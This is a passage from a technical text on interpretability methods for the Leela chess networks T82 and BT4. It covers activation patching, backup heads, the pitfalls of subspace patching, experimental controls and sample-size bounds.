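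Sandmann and colleagues found that cutting the look-ahead connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 of T82 removes the right move from first place more often than cutting it in L12H12 alone. This is the best evidence of a backup in T82, but the test concerns the move output. It also doesn't show whether L13H3 becomes more active after the cut or was already sending the same information.

To tell these apart, a researcher can compare a patch's direct effect on the value head, measured with all later outputs held at their clean values, with its total effect. Suppose a patch lowers the win log odds by 0.6 when the later outputs are fixed and by 0.2 when they are allowed to change. The later components have restored 0.4. The researcher could identify which ones are responsible by checking which outputs changed and fixing them one at a time. If a later component normally strengthens the signal instead,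 the total effect will be larger than the direct one. Where some components restore the evaluation and others strengthen the patch's effect, the two can partly cancel.

Layer normalisation causes some compensation without any learned backup. Suppose two heads add vectors at right angles to each other, with lengths 3 and 4, and nothing else is in the stream. The sum has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the second head's part to 0.8. If a researcher ablates the first head by setting its output to zero, the second head's part has length 1.0 after rescaling. Patching usually causes less of this compensation than ablation, because it replaces the head's output with one of similar length.

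A lack of effect is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Cruz found that probes could accurately read the opponent's moves from T82's activations, but patching the squares where those moves land had little effect. Denoising and patching several squares together can help show whether the network uses that information. T82 has 64,620 pairs of heads, so testing every pair takes about 180 times as many runs as testing each head alone. It is more practical to start with heads that have similar attention patterns or send information to the same square.

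### Directions that work through unused pathways

Researchers often want to change only one concept in a square's vector, such as king safety, so they look for a direction that represents it and swap only the component along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that this can produce an effect even if the network never uses the concept.

The problem arises when a direction combines two others. One varies with the concept but does not affect the output. The other can affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs, so it normally has no effect. In an example with only these two coordinates, the evaluation is $v = v_0 + n$, where $n$ is the second coordinate. The vector is $(1, 0)$ when the king is safe and $(-1, 0)$ when it is exposed. The evaluation is $v_0$ in both cases, so king safety does not affect it.

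Now swap only the part along the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the safe position into the exposed one:

$$(-1, 0) + d\,\big(d \cdot (2, 0)\big) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The evaluation rises by 1 only because the patch pushes the second coordinate to a value that neither position produces. The rise could be mistaken for evidence that the network values a safe king. Copying the whole vector gives $(1, 0)$ and correctly leaves the evaluation unchanged.

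T82's value head ignores many dimensions, some of which may well vary with king safety. A direction learned from a probe could combine those dimensions with others that the value head does use.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole vector into a general test. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' vectors and $g$ the gradient of the evaluation, which describes its response to small changes. For small differences, copying the whole vector has the effect $g \cdot \Delta$. If $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ are directions at right angles that together span the space, the effects of swapping the parts along each one add up to the same total:

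$$\sum_k (g \cdot d_k)(d_k \cdot \Delta) = g \cdot \Delta$$

When the total is positive, one direction's contribution can exceed it only if the combined contribution of the others is negative. In the toy example, the diagonal direction contributes +1 and the perpendicular direction contributes −1.

They found such excesses throughout published work on language models. In CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. They also trained their own directions on a movie-review task, just before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In six small models, the learned directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect. Most of the excess came from the usual training objective, which rewards ever larger effects. Across fourteen models, an objective that aimed to match the effect of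 changing the input produced results close to that effect.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret individual cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that others dispute that an unused pathway caused the best-known one. But their test doesn't depend on the answer, because an effect larger than that of the whole vector needs explaining whatever its cause.

When another square holds the same information, patching the whole vector at one square can have little effect. That effect is then too low a reference, and a direction might exceed it for a legitimate reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measure how much a site adds when they swap it together with another region of the same layer, and use the larger of the two effects as the reference. For T82, the second region could be the king's square, the edited square or the target square of the best move.

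This problem doesn't affect Jenner and colleagues' square maps, which were made by copying whole activation vectors, without learning a direction. It could affect experiments that patch along a probe's direction or steer the network as Sandmann and colleagues did.

### Controls for a study of Leela's evaluation

| Control | How to use it on Leela | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Compare a missing g2 pawn with a missing b2 pawn | An effect of material mistaken for king safety |
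| Related-concept directions | Shift the same distance along directions for open files or nearby attackers | A broader concept behind the effect, as with pins |
| Random directions | Shift the same distance along many random directions | General damage to the network |
| Whole-vector reference | Copy the full vector on the same square and layer | A learned direction that does more than the network does |
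| Held-out position types | Find a head with missing pawns, then test it with missing knights | A label that is too broad or simply wrong, as with forks |
| Both patching directions | Run noising and denoising on every pair | Copies and backups that noising alone would miss |
| A second network | Repeat the test on T82 and BT4 | A result peculiar to one network |

Random directions are the weakest of these controls, and comparing related concepts with each other is a harder test. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector's component along any given direction is typically only about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6% of its length. A random shift therefore usually misses the directions that affect the output, and nearly any meaningful direction will do better. When Sandmann and colleagues steered T82, the threat concepts clearly beat 50 random vectors, but other chess concepts also did better than random,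 though their gains were smaller or less consistent than those of the safety concepts.

Held-out positions need to differ from the original ones in ways that could change the result. Randomly splitting similar puzzles into two halves guards against a lucky choice of settings, but both halves contain the same mix of sacrifices and mates. A useful test for the evaluation would find the important squares in type-112 puzzles, then check them in type-123 puzzles and in quiet positions with no winning move. It should also include positions in which the player to move is losing, since every puzzle starts with a winning move available.

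*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating which inputs and patches an average covers before measuring it. A researcher who then samples some patches more often than planned can correct for this with weights, and the same method works for positions. For example, a researcher can weight the filtered set of Lichess puzzles to estimate an average for the original mix. Puzzles whose first two targets coincide make up 47% of the original mix and 83% of the filtered set, so each gets a weight of 0.47/0.83, or 0.57. Each of the others gets 0.53/0.17, or 3.1. These weights correct only for the share of each group, so the estimate is still affected by the filtered puzzles being harder than the ones the filters removed.

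Asiaee also gives sample sizes for scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of the gap that a patch transfers. To know the average within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 pairs. With 50 pairs, near the minimum size of Cruz's groups, the guaranteed error is 0.19. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. If the researcher instead checks results along the way and stops when they look clear, the simplest valid method gives an error of 0.11 for the same 738 pairs. Asiaee's more efficient method needs 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the simple one. Both methods require shares below 0 to be set to 0 and shares above 1 to be set to 1. This would hide patches that overshoot or work in the wrong direction, so the original values are worth publishing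 too.

Few studies yet test a second network. The pin study used two sizes of the same design. Sandmann and colleagues found in several Leela networks that middle layers solve puzzles that the final output gets wrong, but they ran their causal tests only on T82. Head numbers don't correspond across networks (L12H12 in BT4 has no special connection with L12H12 in T82), so the comparison has to use roles, such as the edited square, the king's square or the head with the largest effect on the evaluation.

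These controls require a manageable amount of compute. Patching every square after every layer, in both directions, for 1,000 concept pairs and 1,000 matched control pairs in T82 and BT4 would take 7.7 million patched runs in total. That is about a third of the number needed to patch every square in Jenner and colleagues' full set of puzzles.
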